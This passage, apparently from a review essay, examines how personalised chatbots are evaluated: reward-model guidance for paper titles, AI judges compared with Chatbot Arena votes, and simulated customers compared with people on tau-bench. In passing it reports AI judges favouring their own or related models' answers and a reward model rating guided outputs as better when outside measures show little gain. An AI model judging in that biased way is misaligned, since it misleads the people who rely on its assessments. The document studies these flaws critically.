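On Pref-LaMP, none of the available measures predicted the quality of new titles. Tau with ROUGE-1 was between −0.19 and −0.02 across the four chatbot sizes for reward-model accuracy, the accuracy of the guidance formula and the self-judged win rate. Global RM and LoRE differed by 19 points in accuracy but produced the same ROUGE-1. With the 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot, Global RM, LoRE and MPU-Avg all scored 45.47, against 43.83 without guidance. Such similar gains probably had little to do with what each reward model had learned about users.

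The design of Pref-LaMP may partly explain this. Because the rejected title belongs to a different paper, a reward model can get most pairs right by matching the title's topic to the abstract. Topic matching requires no knowledge of the researcher's taste and is of little help to a chatbot that already has the abstract. It would also explain why the pooled reward models were as accurate as the best personal one. The reward models were also small, at 135 million parameters for TLDR and 500 million for the other datasets, so larger ones might provide better guidance.

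The evidence is more favourable for general-purpose reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models' accuracy in skills that most users value alike, reports a high correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the answers that people can get by using the models, in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

The link between a reward model's benchmark score and its performance in use seems weaker for personal preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) started from lists of points that particular users wanted an answer to cover. A language model wrote one answer that followed each list and one that avoided it, and reward models had to pick the first. The team then applied six reward models to a small chatbot, and an AI judge marked the chatbot's answers against the same lists. Using the same lists for both tests should raise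 the correlation between them, but the rank correlation was only 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two older personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14. With only six reward models, none of these figures is clearly different from zero.

### Showing the chatbot the user's choices

The best method in the study by Rezk and colleagues used no reward model. They put eight of the user's earlier choices, either picked at random or retrieved for relevance, into the prompt before the chatbot wrote its title.

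| Size of chatbot (parameters) | Unguided | Best reward-guided result | With retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

The figures are ROUGE-1 scores. Examples helped only the larger chatbots, and slightly lowered the score at 0.5 billion parameters. From 3 billion parameters upwards, examples beat every reward model, so Rezk and colleagues recommend them over the published personal reward models for chatbots in that range.

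Some of this advantage may come from shared vocabulary. A researcher tends to write several papers on one subject, so the retrieved titles are likely to contain technical terms that also appear in the new one. Copying those terms raises ROUGE-1 even if the chatbot hasn't learned how the researcher likes to phrase titles.

### Is the author's title the best title?

Word overlap with a person's own text is also a proxy for that person's judgment. It has a major advantage over the self-judged win rate because the reward model had no part in writing the author's title. But a chatbot can write a good title that uses few of the author's words, and ROUGE-1 would give it a low score.

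People would score poorly on this measure. Rehman, Sanyal and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Titles for Research Papers Using Language Models*, found that when several experts wrote titles for the same abstracts, their titles overlapped less with the author's, and less with one another, than trained models' titles did with the author's. An abstract rarely has a single correct title, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of a few ROUGE-1 points reflects a difference in quality.

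Readers may prefer a title the author didn't write. For *Transformers Go for the LOLs* (2022), 15 annotators saw abstracts with six candidate titles each and picked the two best and the two worst. They rated one model's titles above the authors' own. The researchers suggest that authors may base their titles on the whole paper, and that annotators who see only the abstract can't appreciate this.

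These annotators were outsiders, but in a small test reported in *Improving Scientific Article Visibility by Neural Title Simplification* (Shvets, 2019), researchers ranked titles for their own papers and for colleagues' papers by which they would click on in a daily email. The original titles had an average rank of 4.3, where 1 is best, while a version that kept roughly the first 75 characters averaged 1.9. The test shows that what people write can differ from what they would choose, but it covered only five papers, all with unusually long titles, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

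The fall from 45.5 to 38.9 under Global RM-v2 therefore doesn't prove that the researchers would have liked the guided titles less. BERTScore, which gives credit for similar meaning as well as identical words, also fell, from 70.2 to 69.0. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the guidance only changed the wording harmlessly. The experiment does show that a reward model can score guided titles as better in nearly every comparison when an outside measure finds little or no improvement. To find out which titles the researchers prefer, someone would have to show them both sets.

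Later work has used word overlap as a target instead of a check. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, had a chatbot write 64 answers to each prompt and compared ways of picking one. They set the upper limit by picking the answer that overlapped most with the user's own text. The best general-purpose reward models achieved at most 23% of that possible gain, and under 12% on eight of nine datasets. The upper limit is somewhat inflated because the best match among 64 answers is partly due to luck.

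The team then trained a small ranking model to predict ROUGE-L, a relative of ROUGE-1 that takes word order into account. It outperformed the general-purpose reward models on all nine datasets. To rule out that it had merely learned its training measure, the team also scored its picks with BLEU, another measure of word overlap, and it outperformed them again. BLEU is a partly independent check, since the two measures picked the same best answer from the 64 in only 12% to 37% of cases. But both reward similarity to the user's text, so neither would show if users preferred something else. The team leaves a study with people for future work.

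### Users built from reward models

An evaluation can also become circular before any chatbot is involved, if a model defines the users. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, wanted a large population with varied tastes on which to test personalisation methods. They collected 10,402 prompts with eight good answers each and scored every answer with 10 existing reward models. Each "user" is a weighted sum of these scores:

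$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{ib}\, \mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

Here $\mathrm{RM}_b$ is one of the reward models, and $w_{ib}$ is the weight that user $i$ gives it. The weights are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the weight spreads over the reward models. The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.05$. At that value, a user's largest weight averages more than 0.7, so a typical user is mostly one reward model with small contributions from others.

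In those experiments, a chatbot saw up to five answers that the user's formula had ranked highest on other prompts. It then answered a new prompt, and the same formula marked the result. This fairly tests whether a method can learn a hidden set of preferences from a few examples. A higher mark is circular evidence only if someone takes it to mean that people would be happier, because the reward models supplied both the preferences and the marks. Zollo and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim to depict human behaviour faithfully, and present the benchmark as a testing ground for methods.

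The simulated population's answers to questions from American opinion surveys scored 0.839 against those of the US population, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This was higher than any language model scored in the original study of those surveys. However, the score compares populations, so it could be high even if no individual simulated user were realistic. For example, if 60% of people support one policy and 60% support another, a simulated population can reproduce both figures while combining the two opinions in ways that are rare among real people.

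Simulated choices can also be labeled with the name of a human dataset. When Rezk and colleagues examined the code for PReF, one of the personal reward models in their comparison, they found that its "PRISM" preferences came from GPT-4o-mini. PReF needs many users' opinions on the same pair of answers, which the real conversations in PRISM don't provide. Its developers therefore had GPT-4o-mini judge each of 1,809 pairs as 50 different users, as they say in their paper. PReF correctly predicted people's actual choices in PRISM 62.7% of the time for users it had not been trained on, slightly below the 64.5% of a pooled reward model.

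### One judge for the clicks and the scores

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, October 2026) presents a benchmark that extends this approach to chatbots that learn during use. It simulates a tutoring service with six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples. Each student asks 24 questions. For each question, the service shows answers in two of the styles, and the student clicks on one. The aim is to learn quickly which styles to show.

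The language model gpt-6-luna plays the students, each from a written profile. It chooses between each pair of answers 16 times, with their order and labels varied, and the researchers turn these choices into a probability that the student prefers one answer to the other. The benchmark draws the students' clicks from these probabilities, and the researchers fit a Bradley–Terry model to the same probabilities to estimate how much each answer is worth to the student. The final score compares the worth of the answers shown with that of the best ones available, on a scale where random pairs score 0 and always showing the two best answers scores 100.

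If gpt-6-luna misjudges what a certain kind of student wants, the service learns the mistake from the clicks and then scores higher for having learned it. gpt-6-luna's inconsistencies also become part of the standard used to score the service. Its preferences changed noticeably with the order of the answers (the two orders correlated at 0.65 to 0.72), and averaging over both orders removes only its general preference for the first answer.

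The researchers acknowledge that the same judge supplies both parts, and they repeated the full benchmark with a second judge, a model called Jev. The table shows how their method, CODuel, and its closest competitor scored on three groups of new students.

| Students | CODuel, gpt-6-luna | Closest competitor | CODuel, Jev | Closest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hand-written profiles | 48 | 33 (CoLSTIM) | 59 | 45 (COLDB-LR) |
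| Combinations of traits | 44 | 38 (COLDB) | 55 | 44 (HierTS) |
| Combinations with added quirks | 46 | 38 (COLDB) | 53 | 40 (COLDB) |

CODuel came first every time, so its lead doesn't depend on one judge's quirks. The scores rose by 7 to 11 points, however, and a different method came second in two of the three groups. CODuel's first place among simulated students is therefore fairly secure, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

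The second run is as circular as the first, though, because Jev supplied both the clicks and the preferences used to score the result. A stricter test would use one judge's clicks for learning and the other's preferences for scoring. Puech and colleagues ran a similar test without the learning. For each student, they found the best fixed pair of styles according to gpt-6-luna and scored it by Jev's preferences. These pairs reached 85, 73 and 76 in the three groups. The best pairs by Jev's own preferences reached 87, 83 and 83, so the choice of judge changed the score by up to 10 points.

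That difference can only reveal errors that the two judges don't share. On a sample of 204 comparisons, the judges chose the same answer 81.4% of the time. Two of the paper's authors, working from the same student profiles, agreed with each other 69.6% of the time, and each judge agreed with them about 73.5% of the time on average. The two authors' choices are the benchmark's only human data. One of these authors had also written the profiles, and no student of the kinds described chose between the answers.

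## AI judges compared with human votes

An AI judge is easier to check when people have already voted on the same answers. Chatbot Arena, a website run by a company now called Arena, collects such votes. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. The answers aren't tailored to the user, but each vote is a first-person judgment because the voter is the person who asked.

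Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five AI judges re-judge 4,000 of these contests. They preregistered the prompt, hypotheses and analysis code before requesting any of the judgments used in the results. The votes come from a release of 140,000 conversations, which LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* dates from 17 April to 25 July 2025.

### Five judges and nine chatbots

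The contests covered nine chatbots in 33 pairings, with about 120 contests per pairing. Han and Kim kept only contests in which the user had chosen one of the two answers. Each judge read the request and both answers, without the chatbots' names, and decided which answer served the request better. It did this twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and if its two decisions differed, its verdict counted as a tie.

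Earlier studies, including *AlpacaFarm*, found that judges can disagree with people about many single answers and still rank systems much as people do. Han and Kim therefore predicted a median kappa below 0.6 for single contests and a median Kendall's tau above 0.8 for rankings. The last column of the table covers the 23 pairings in which the voters had a statistically clear favourite. It shows how many of these also had a clear favourite according to the judge, and how often the two favourites matched.

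| Judge | Kappa, single contests | Tau, ranking | Clear favourites that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 20 of 21 |

The AI judges' agreement with voters on single contests was low, as predicted, but the median Kendall's tau between their rankings of the chatbots and the voters' ranking was only 0.67. The nine chatbots form 36 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite each ordered two of these pairs differently from the voters, Opus and Sonnet each ordered six differently, and Luna fifteen. A majority vote of all five judges did no better than the best single judge.

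Luna is the model that played the students in Puech and colleagues' tutoring benchmark. It may have done poorly because Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off. Without Luna, the median tau rises to 0.78, still below the predicted 0.8. The kappas are also lower than they would be in a test that allowed for ties, because the judges called ties in 12% to 22% of contests and the selected voters never did.

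The larger Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, agreed with the voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, also found that a more expensive judge isn't necessarily closer to the reference labels. A mid-priced Gemini model reached the highest agreement, 71.0%, among the judges and bias corrections in that study. The largest bias favoured certain styles, mostly formatted text over plain prose.

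### When two judges agree

Developers without human votes often check a comparison by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this check with the three cheap judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On the 23 pairings with a clear human favourite, a single judge's clear conclusions were right 80% of the time on average, compared with 90% for conclusions that two judges shared.

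The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 pairings and wrong on the same one, so checking one against the other changed nothing. Checking either against Luna produced eight shared conclusions, seven of them right, and left the other 15 pairings without a conclusion. A developer who sees two judges agree cannot tell which of these situations applies.

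Agreement among the judges is even weaker evidence for a single answer. In contests where all three cheap judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Arena ran a similar test with twelve judges on 1,460 contests from 2026. According to Han and Kim's account, the voter agreed with a unanimous panel only 60.6% of the time.

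Some of this disagreement must come from the voters, because no judge can match every vote when users' preferences vary. Han and Kim had only one vote per contest, so they could not separate this variation from a bias that the judges share. Two of their later analyses suggest that variation among voters explains much of the disagreement. All three judges disagreed with the voter less often when the gap between the two chatbots was wide, and they all reached the same wrong conclusion about only one pairing as a whole.

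But variation among voters can't explain all the disagreement between AI judges and human votes. Arena reports that its own reward model, trained on millions of votes, predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than leading AI judges. A model can't learn to predict random noise, so the judges must be missing some systematic pattern in what voters like. Arena offers this reward model as part of an evaluation product, so it has an interest in the result.

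### Preferences for particular providers

Han and Kim measured how much more often each judge favoured a provider's chatbots than the voters did. The figures are in percentage points, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus (Anthropic) | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
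| Haiku (Anthropic) | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| Luna (OpenAI) | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Flash-Lite (Google) | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured chatbots from their own provider, but Haiku marked down other Anthropic chatbots, and Luna most favoured a competitor's chatbot. The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine chatbots, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth.

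These preferences help to explain the rankings. The voters had put chatbots from Google and OpenAI in the first four places and three from Anthropic in the last three. Luna favoured the chatbots at the bottom, which scrambled the order. Haiku and Flash-Lite departed from the voters just as systematically, but they raised the chatbots at the top and lowered those at the bottom, which widened the gaps and kept the order. Some of this widening may occur because these two judges are less erratic than individual voters, whose variation pulls every win rate towards 50%. Either way, a tau of 0.89 does not show that a judge measured how strongly people preferred one chatbot to another.

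In *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, Arena (2026) reports that AI judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people preferred those responses. Shared training data may be one source of this bias, since Li et al. (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favour "student" models related to them. The size of the effect is hard to establish because such measurements contain a confound, which Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) identify in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They estimate that removing it could cut the measurement error by 89.6%.

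### More verdicts from the same judge

A wide gap between two chatbots takes fewer judgments to detect than a narrow one. Han and Kim studied the 23 pairings in which one chatbot won at least 60% of the votes. They repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 contests and checked whether each sample had the same winner as the full set of votes. They considered a sample size sufficient if this happened at least 95% of the time.

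With human votes, 25 contests were enough for 15 pairings, 50 for another seven and 100 for the last. With Haiku or Flash-Lite as the judge, 25 contests were enough for 22 of the 23 pairings. Sonnet failed on 6 pairings, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16 at every number of contests tested. On those pairings, the judge either favoured the other chatbot or rated the two almost equally, so more verdicts would mostly have reinforced the same result.

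The remaining pairings were closer. In 10 of the 33, even the full set of votes showed no statistically clear favourite, so a judge had no firm human conclusion to match.

### Repeatable judges that disagree with people

Chehbouni and colleagues note that research on AI judges has focused more on reliability than on validity. A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when asked again, and valid if it measures what its users want to measure.

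*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured the consistency and reliability of two small AI judges that can run on a local computer. GPT-2, an early language model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people rated each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge rated it three times.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
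| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The judge that repeated itself more often was further from the human scores. The people's ratings correlated at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them can't explain this. The two judges correlated more with each other, at 0.531, than either did with people. Their correlations with people also depended on the task. On factual questions they were 0.59 for Llama and 0.68 for Qwen, but on writing they were 0.16 and 0.13.

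Both judges are small and dated, and GPT-2's answers are much weaker than a modern chatbot's, so the correlations may not hold for current systems. But reliability and validity also differ in newer judges. When Han and Kim had about 500 contests judged three times, Flash-Lite gave the same verdict on each contest all three times, but its kappa with the voters was only 0.30.

Another sanity check gives a judge two identical answers and looks for a false preference. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 102 questions with two Qwen models as judges, and neither ever preferred one copy. The judges also compared pairs in which a benchmark had labelled one answer as better. One judge picked the better answer 82.4% of the time with neutral instructions. Stricter instructions lowered this to 58.8%, although the judge still passed the test with identical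 answers. A judge that calls a tie unless one answer is clearly better will do well on identical answers but miss many real differences.

### Doubts about the human standard

Chehbouni and colleagues identify and dispute four assumptions behind AI judging: that language models can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they save money. They argue that a correlation with human ratings is weak evidence for the first assumption if the ratings are themselves a poor measure.

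One example is SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries that researchers often use to validate AI judges. The original annotators rated "fluency" from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. One later study had an AI judge rate each summary separately from 1 to 3, using its own definition of fluency. Another used scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 100, and confused poor fluency with "disfluency", a speech disorder. A third gave no definition. All three studies compared their results with the same human ratings, but it is unclear whether the AI judges and the annotators were rating the same quality.

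Defenders of AI judging can reply that people are inconsistent too. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, argue that human labels are too unreliable to serve as a gold standard, because annotators disagree, overlook small errors in long answers and favour answers that match their false beliefs. In their study, 20 graduate students compared pairs of answers to 50 questions. The students' judgments conflicted in 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from chatbots of very different ability. When one capable chatbot had written all the answers, the judgments conflicted in 33.2% of pairs, and a comparison took 10.4 minutes on average.

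Feng and colleagues propose a test of judges that needs no human labels. It checks whether a judge keeps its preference when the two answers swap places, and whether a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict in 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones. The students' rates were higher, but they measure disagreement between people, because different students judged each order, whereas the model judged both orders itself.

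The test detects bad judges. Across 13 models, those that contradicted themselves more also made more errors on two labelled benchmarks, with rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. But a judge can pass the test and still be useless. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself.

How much human error matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A careful judge can catch a mistake in a proof that most voters miss. But if the purpose is to learn which answer users want, their votes are the evidence, even if some would vote differently after learning of an error. Two users who disagree may then both be right about their own preferences, and pooling their votes hides the difference.

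### From the overall ranking to one user's ranking

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) examined how well Chatbot Arena's pooled ranking matches the preferences of individual users. They selected the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times in an older data release covering 20 chatbots. For each user, they ranked the chatbots that user had seen and compared the result with the pooled ranking of the same chatbots.

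Two rating methods produced each user's ranking. The Bradley–Terry model was fitted to all of a user's votes together, while Elo, a system from chess, updated the ratings after every contest. In Elo, the winner takes up to 32 points from the loser, and takes more for an unexpected win. The average Spearman correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo and only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry.

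Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking misleads most users. They suspect that even the Elo figure overstates the agreement, because Elo smooths individual preferences towards the aggregate. That explanation is doubtful, since each user's Elo ratings use only that user's votes and contain no information about what other people prefer. Elo keeps ratings close to their common starting value when there are few votes, which limits the effect of a lucky win. A plain Bradley–Terry fit has no such limit, so a chatbot that won its only two contests would receive an infinitely high reward. If users' tastes had nothing to do with the overall ranking, Elo ratings from the same votes should not have correlated clearly with it, so the 0.04 is poor evidence about taste.

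Even the Elo figure may largely reflect noise. The users submitted 59 different queries on average, and 20 chatbots form 190 possible pairs, so a typical user never saw most of the pairs. In Han and Kim's data, reliably identifying the winner of one pair took 25 to 100 votes.

A rough calculation shows how much noise to expect. Suppose that all users had exactly the same tastes, and that the chatbots' true win rates were spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points. A user with 59 votes would see each chatbot about six times, which gives a standard error of about 20 points for each win rate. The user's observed win rates would then correlate with the true ones at about

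$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{15^2 + 20^2}} = 0.60$$

For a user with 25 votes, the standard error would be about 32 points and the correlation about 0.43. So a population with no individual differences could produce correlations near the observed average. The 15-point spread is an assumption. A wider spread would raise the expected correlations and leave more of the shortfall for taste to explain.

A better test would split each user's votes in half and use each half to rank the chatbots separately. If the two rankings resembled each other more than they resembled the overall ranking, the user would have a stable taste of their own.

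Gârbacea and colleagues offer another kind of evidence that the differences are real. They trained a neural network to predict users' ratings from the topics and style of their queries, which would not work if the differences were pure noise. On 18 users held out from training, the network's error was lower than that of a prediction based on average ratings, by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley–Terry. However, they also chose the network's design by its error on those 18 users, so the improvement looks larger than it would be on new users.

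If the differences are real, they could come from the topics users ask about rather than from their tastes. One user asked mostly about history and government, while another's queries covered more than 20 topics. Two people who like the same kind of answer could still rank the chatbots differently if different chatbots do well on the subjects they ask about.

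## Simulated users and people given the same tasks

The AI judges in Han and Kim's study read finished answers. A simulated user writes half the conversation, so its errors can change both the assistant's behavior and its score. To measure this effect, researchers have asked people and language models to play the same customers with the same assistant. Two of the main studies use a customer-service test that Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in *τ-bench* (2024).

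### How τ-bench works

τ-bench tests agents, which are language models that can act as well as talk by calling software tools. The agent works for an online shop or an airline, with a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

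In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, refunds the right credit card, makes no other changes to the database, and includes the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages.

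A program checks both conditions, so nobody has to rate the conversation. The check works only if each instruction allows a single correct outcome, and Yao and colleagues reworked the instructions over many trial runs to remove ambiguities. They acknowledge that an agent can pass the check and still break the policy, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

The simulated customer affects the agent's score even though it doesn't rate the agent. If it omits a detail or agrees to the wrong change, the final database will be wrong. As the agent, GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but had only about a 25% chance of passing the same task in all eight attempts. Those attempts differed only because of randomness in the two models' wording, so even the 25% figure leaves out variation between customers.

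### Success with people and with simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States and collected three conversations with the agent, GPT-5.2, for each of the 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. Twenty-seven were general-purpose models, and four were specially trained to imitate users or behave like humans.

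The agent passed the automatic check in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Random error in the human figure is only about 4 points either way, which can't explain the 14-point gap. The agent did worse with all four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following instructions for a complicated role, rather than to greater realism.

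Because people talked to only one agent, the experiment shows how far simulators can distort a system's score, but not whether they would rank two agents wrongly. The researchers recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a subset of the tasks.

The participants were also playing a part and had no money at stake. An AI judge screened their conversations and removed those with poor role-playing or careless survey answers. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. Removing people who stray from their instructions probably makes the remaining participants look more like simulators, so the gap between simulators and real customers could be larger than the study found.

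### How the simulators behaved

The researchers compared four kinds of behaviour. These examples set a person beside GPT-4o in the same role.

| Behaviour | Person | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Style, when the agent asked for a name and postcode | Typed the name and postcode and nothing else | Answered in full, friendly sentences |
| Information, when returning an air purifier | Gave details only when asked, over 8 turns | Gave the item, order number and refund method in one message, and finished in 3 turns |
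| Uncertainty, when exchanging a luggage set | Asked whether the exchange was possible | Added doubts throughout, such as "maybe I'm cursed with bad luck today" |
| Reaction to a problem, when the agent found a booking for the wrong trip | Wrote "Wrong reservation" twice | Apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway |

Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People used a polite expression such as "please" or "sorry" in 15.3% of messages, and GPT-4o did in 49.0%. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of messages, people in 7.3%, and UserLM-8B, one of the specialised simulators, in 3.0%. These counts come from word lists and text patterns. They cover all messages, not just those that follow a mistake by the agent, so they are weak evidence about how simulators react to errors.

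Zhou and colleagues combine the comparisons into a User-Sim Index. For each behaviour, they take the simulator's rate $M$ and the people's rate $H$ and calculate

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For GPT-4o's short messages, this gives 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7 out of 100. The index is the average of six scores: four for the kinds of behaviour in the table, one for agreement with people's ratings of the agent, and one for how closely the agent's success rates match at different levels of task difficulty. One group of participants scored 92.7 when compared with the others. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 69.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator.

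The researchers argue that simulators put the agent in "easy mode" by volunteering information and staying cooperative. This is plausible, but simulators differ from people in many ways at once, and the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A simulator can also do well on some components of the index and badly on others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 overall, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 8 points per difficulty level, as little as two groups of people differed from each other. GPT-5.1 behaved more like people and scored 73.5, but the agent's success rates with it were off by 17 points. Someone who only needs a realistic success rate could choose the wrong simulator by relying on the index.

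### Ratings, automatic checks and people's verdicts

After each conversation, the participants rated the agent in a survey, and language models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1, which the researchers chose as a typical example, averaged 1.11 points higher than the participants on a three-point scale of how human the agent felt, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale of willingness to use the agent again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than they did, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings wouldn't correct them.

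The participants also disagreed with the automatic check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. They were therefore no more likely to report a completed task when the conversation had passed the check. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were also nearly the same for passes and failures.

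It is unclear which verdict is right in these cases. A customer may leave satisfied because the agent promised a refund, without noticing that the money went to the wrong card. The check can fail an agent that found another acceptable solution, and it gives a completed request and a correct refusal the same mark. Later audits also found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and scoring. Whatever the cause of the disagreement, a simulator that reproduced the 63.6% pass rate exactly would reveal little about whether customers felt well served.

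### Errors that vary with the task

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using only the retail tasks and GPT-4o as the agent. The agent first attempted all 115 tasks with each of four simulators, before any people took part. It succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two tests could see a gain of about 9 points without changing the agent. Part of the difference may arise because newer models had seen the benchmark in training.

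To compare the simulator with people, the team ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and picked three tasks at each of the agent's six possible pass rates, from 0% to 100%. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks it had never passed with the simulator, and with 39.0% on tasks it had passed 60% of the time. The simulator thus made the hardest tasks look too hard and the moderate ones too easy, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that simulation mostly inflated success rates.

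How Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks explains some of this contrast. An agent that occasionally passes a task can easily fail it five times in a row. If all true success rates are equally likely beforehand, a task with $k$ passes in five runs has an expected rate of $(k+1)/7$. Rerunning the same simulator would then give about 14% on the hardest tasks and 57% on the moderate ones. So luck could explain nearly half of the underestimate on the hardest tasks, but very little of the overestimate on the moderate ones. With only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could also change the results a lot.

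On average, the simulator overestimated the agent's success in this study as well. Choosing equal numbers of tasks at each level fixed the simulated success rate at 50.0%, while the agent succeeded with 45.2% of the American participants and with 43.5% to 46.2% of those in the other three countries. The full retail set has a larger share of easy tasks, on which the simulator tended to overestimate success, so the gap there would probably be larger.

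The size of the inflation also depends on the simulator. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, success rates with GPT-4o as the simulator were too high or too low by an average of 9.6 points per difficulty level. GPT-4o's overall inflation can't have exceeded 9.6 points, and the 77.8% came from a simulator that inflated success more. The two studies are therefore compatible. Simulators tend to overstate an agent's average success, but the error varies by simulator, and they can understate success on hard tasks.

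### Errors that vary with the speaker

The same simulated score can be roughly right for one group of users and wrong for another. In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues compared White participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of the AAVE speakers. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group took part.

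The simulator's success rates were off by an average of 11.7 points per difficulty level for Standard English speakers and 20.3 points for African American English speakers. Outside the United States, the team recruited only people aged 18 to 34. In that age group, the error was 13.0 points for Standard English speakers, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for Indians and for African American English speakers.

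These errors partly reflect how small the groups are. With about 40 people doing four tasks each, there are only about 27 conversations at each difficulty level. Even a perfect simulator would appear to be off by 7 or 8 points, so the differences between the young groups are uncertain. The overall gap between the two American dialect groups is more certain because each had more than 100 people. But the groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study can't show which features of the conversations caused the gap.

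The simulator also gave a misleading picture of why conversations failed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones, often because people misunderstood something or followed only part of their instructions. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would probably work on the agent's accuracy and overlook its handling of confused customers.

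### Trying to fix the simulator with a better prompt

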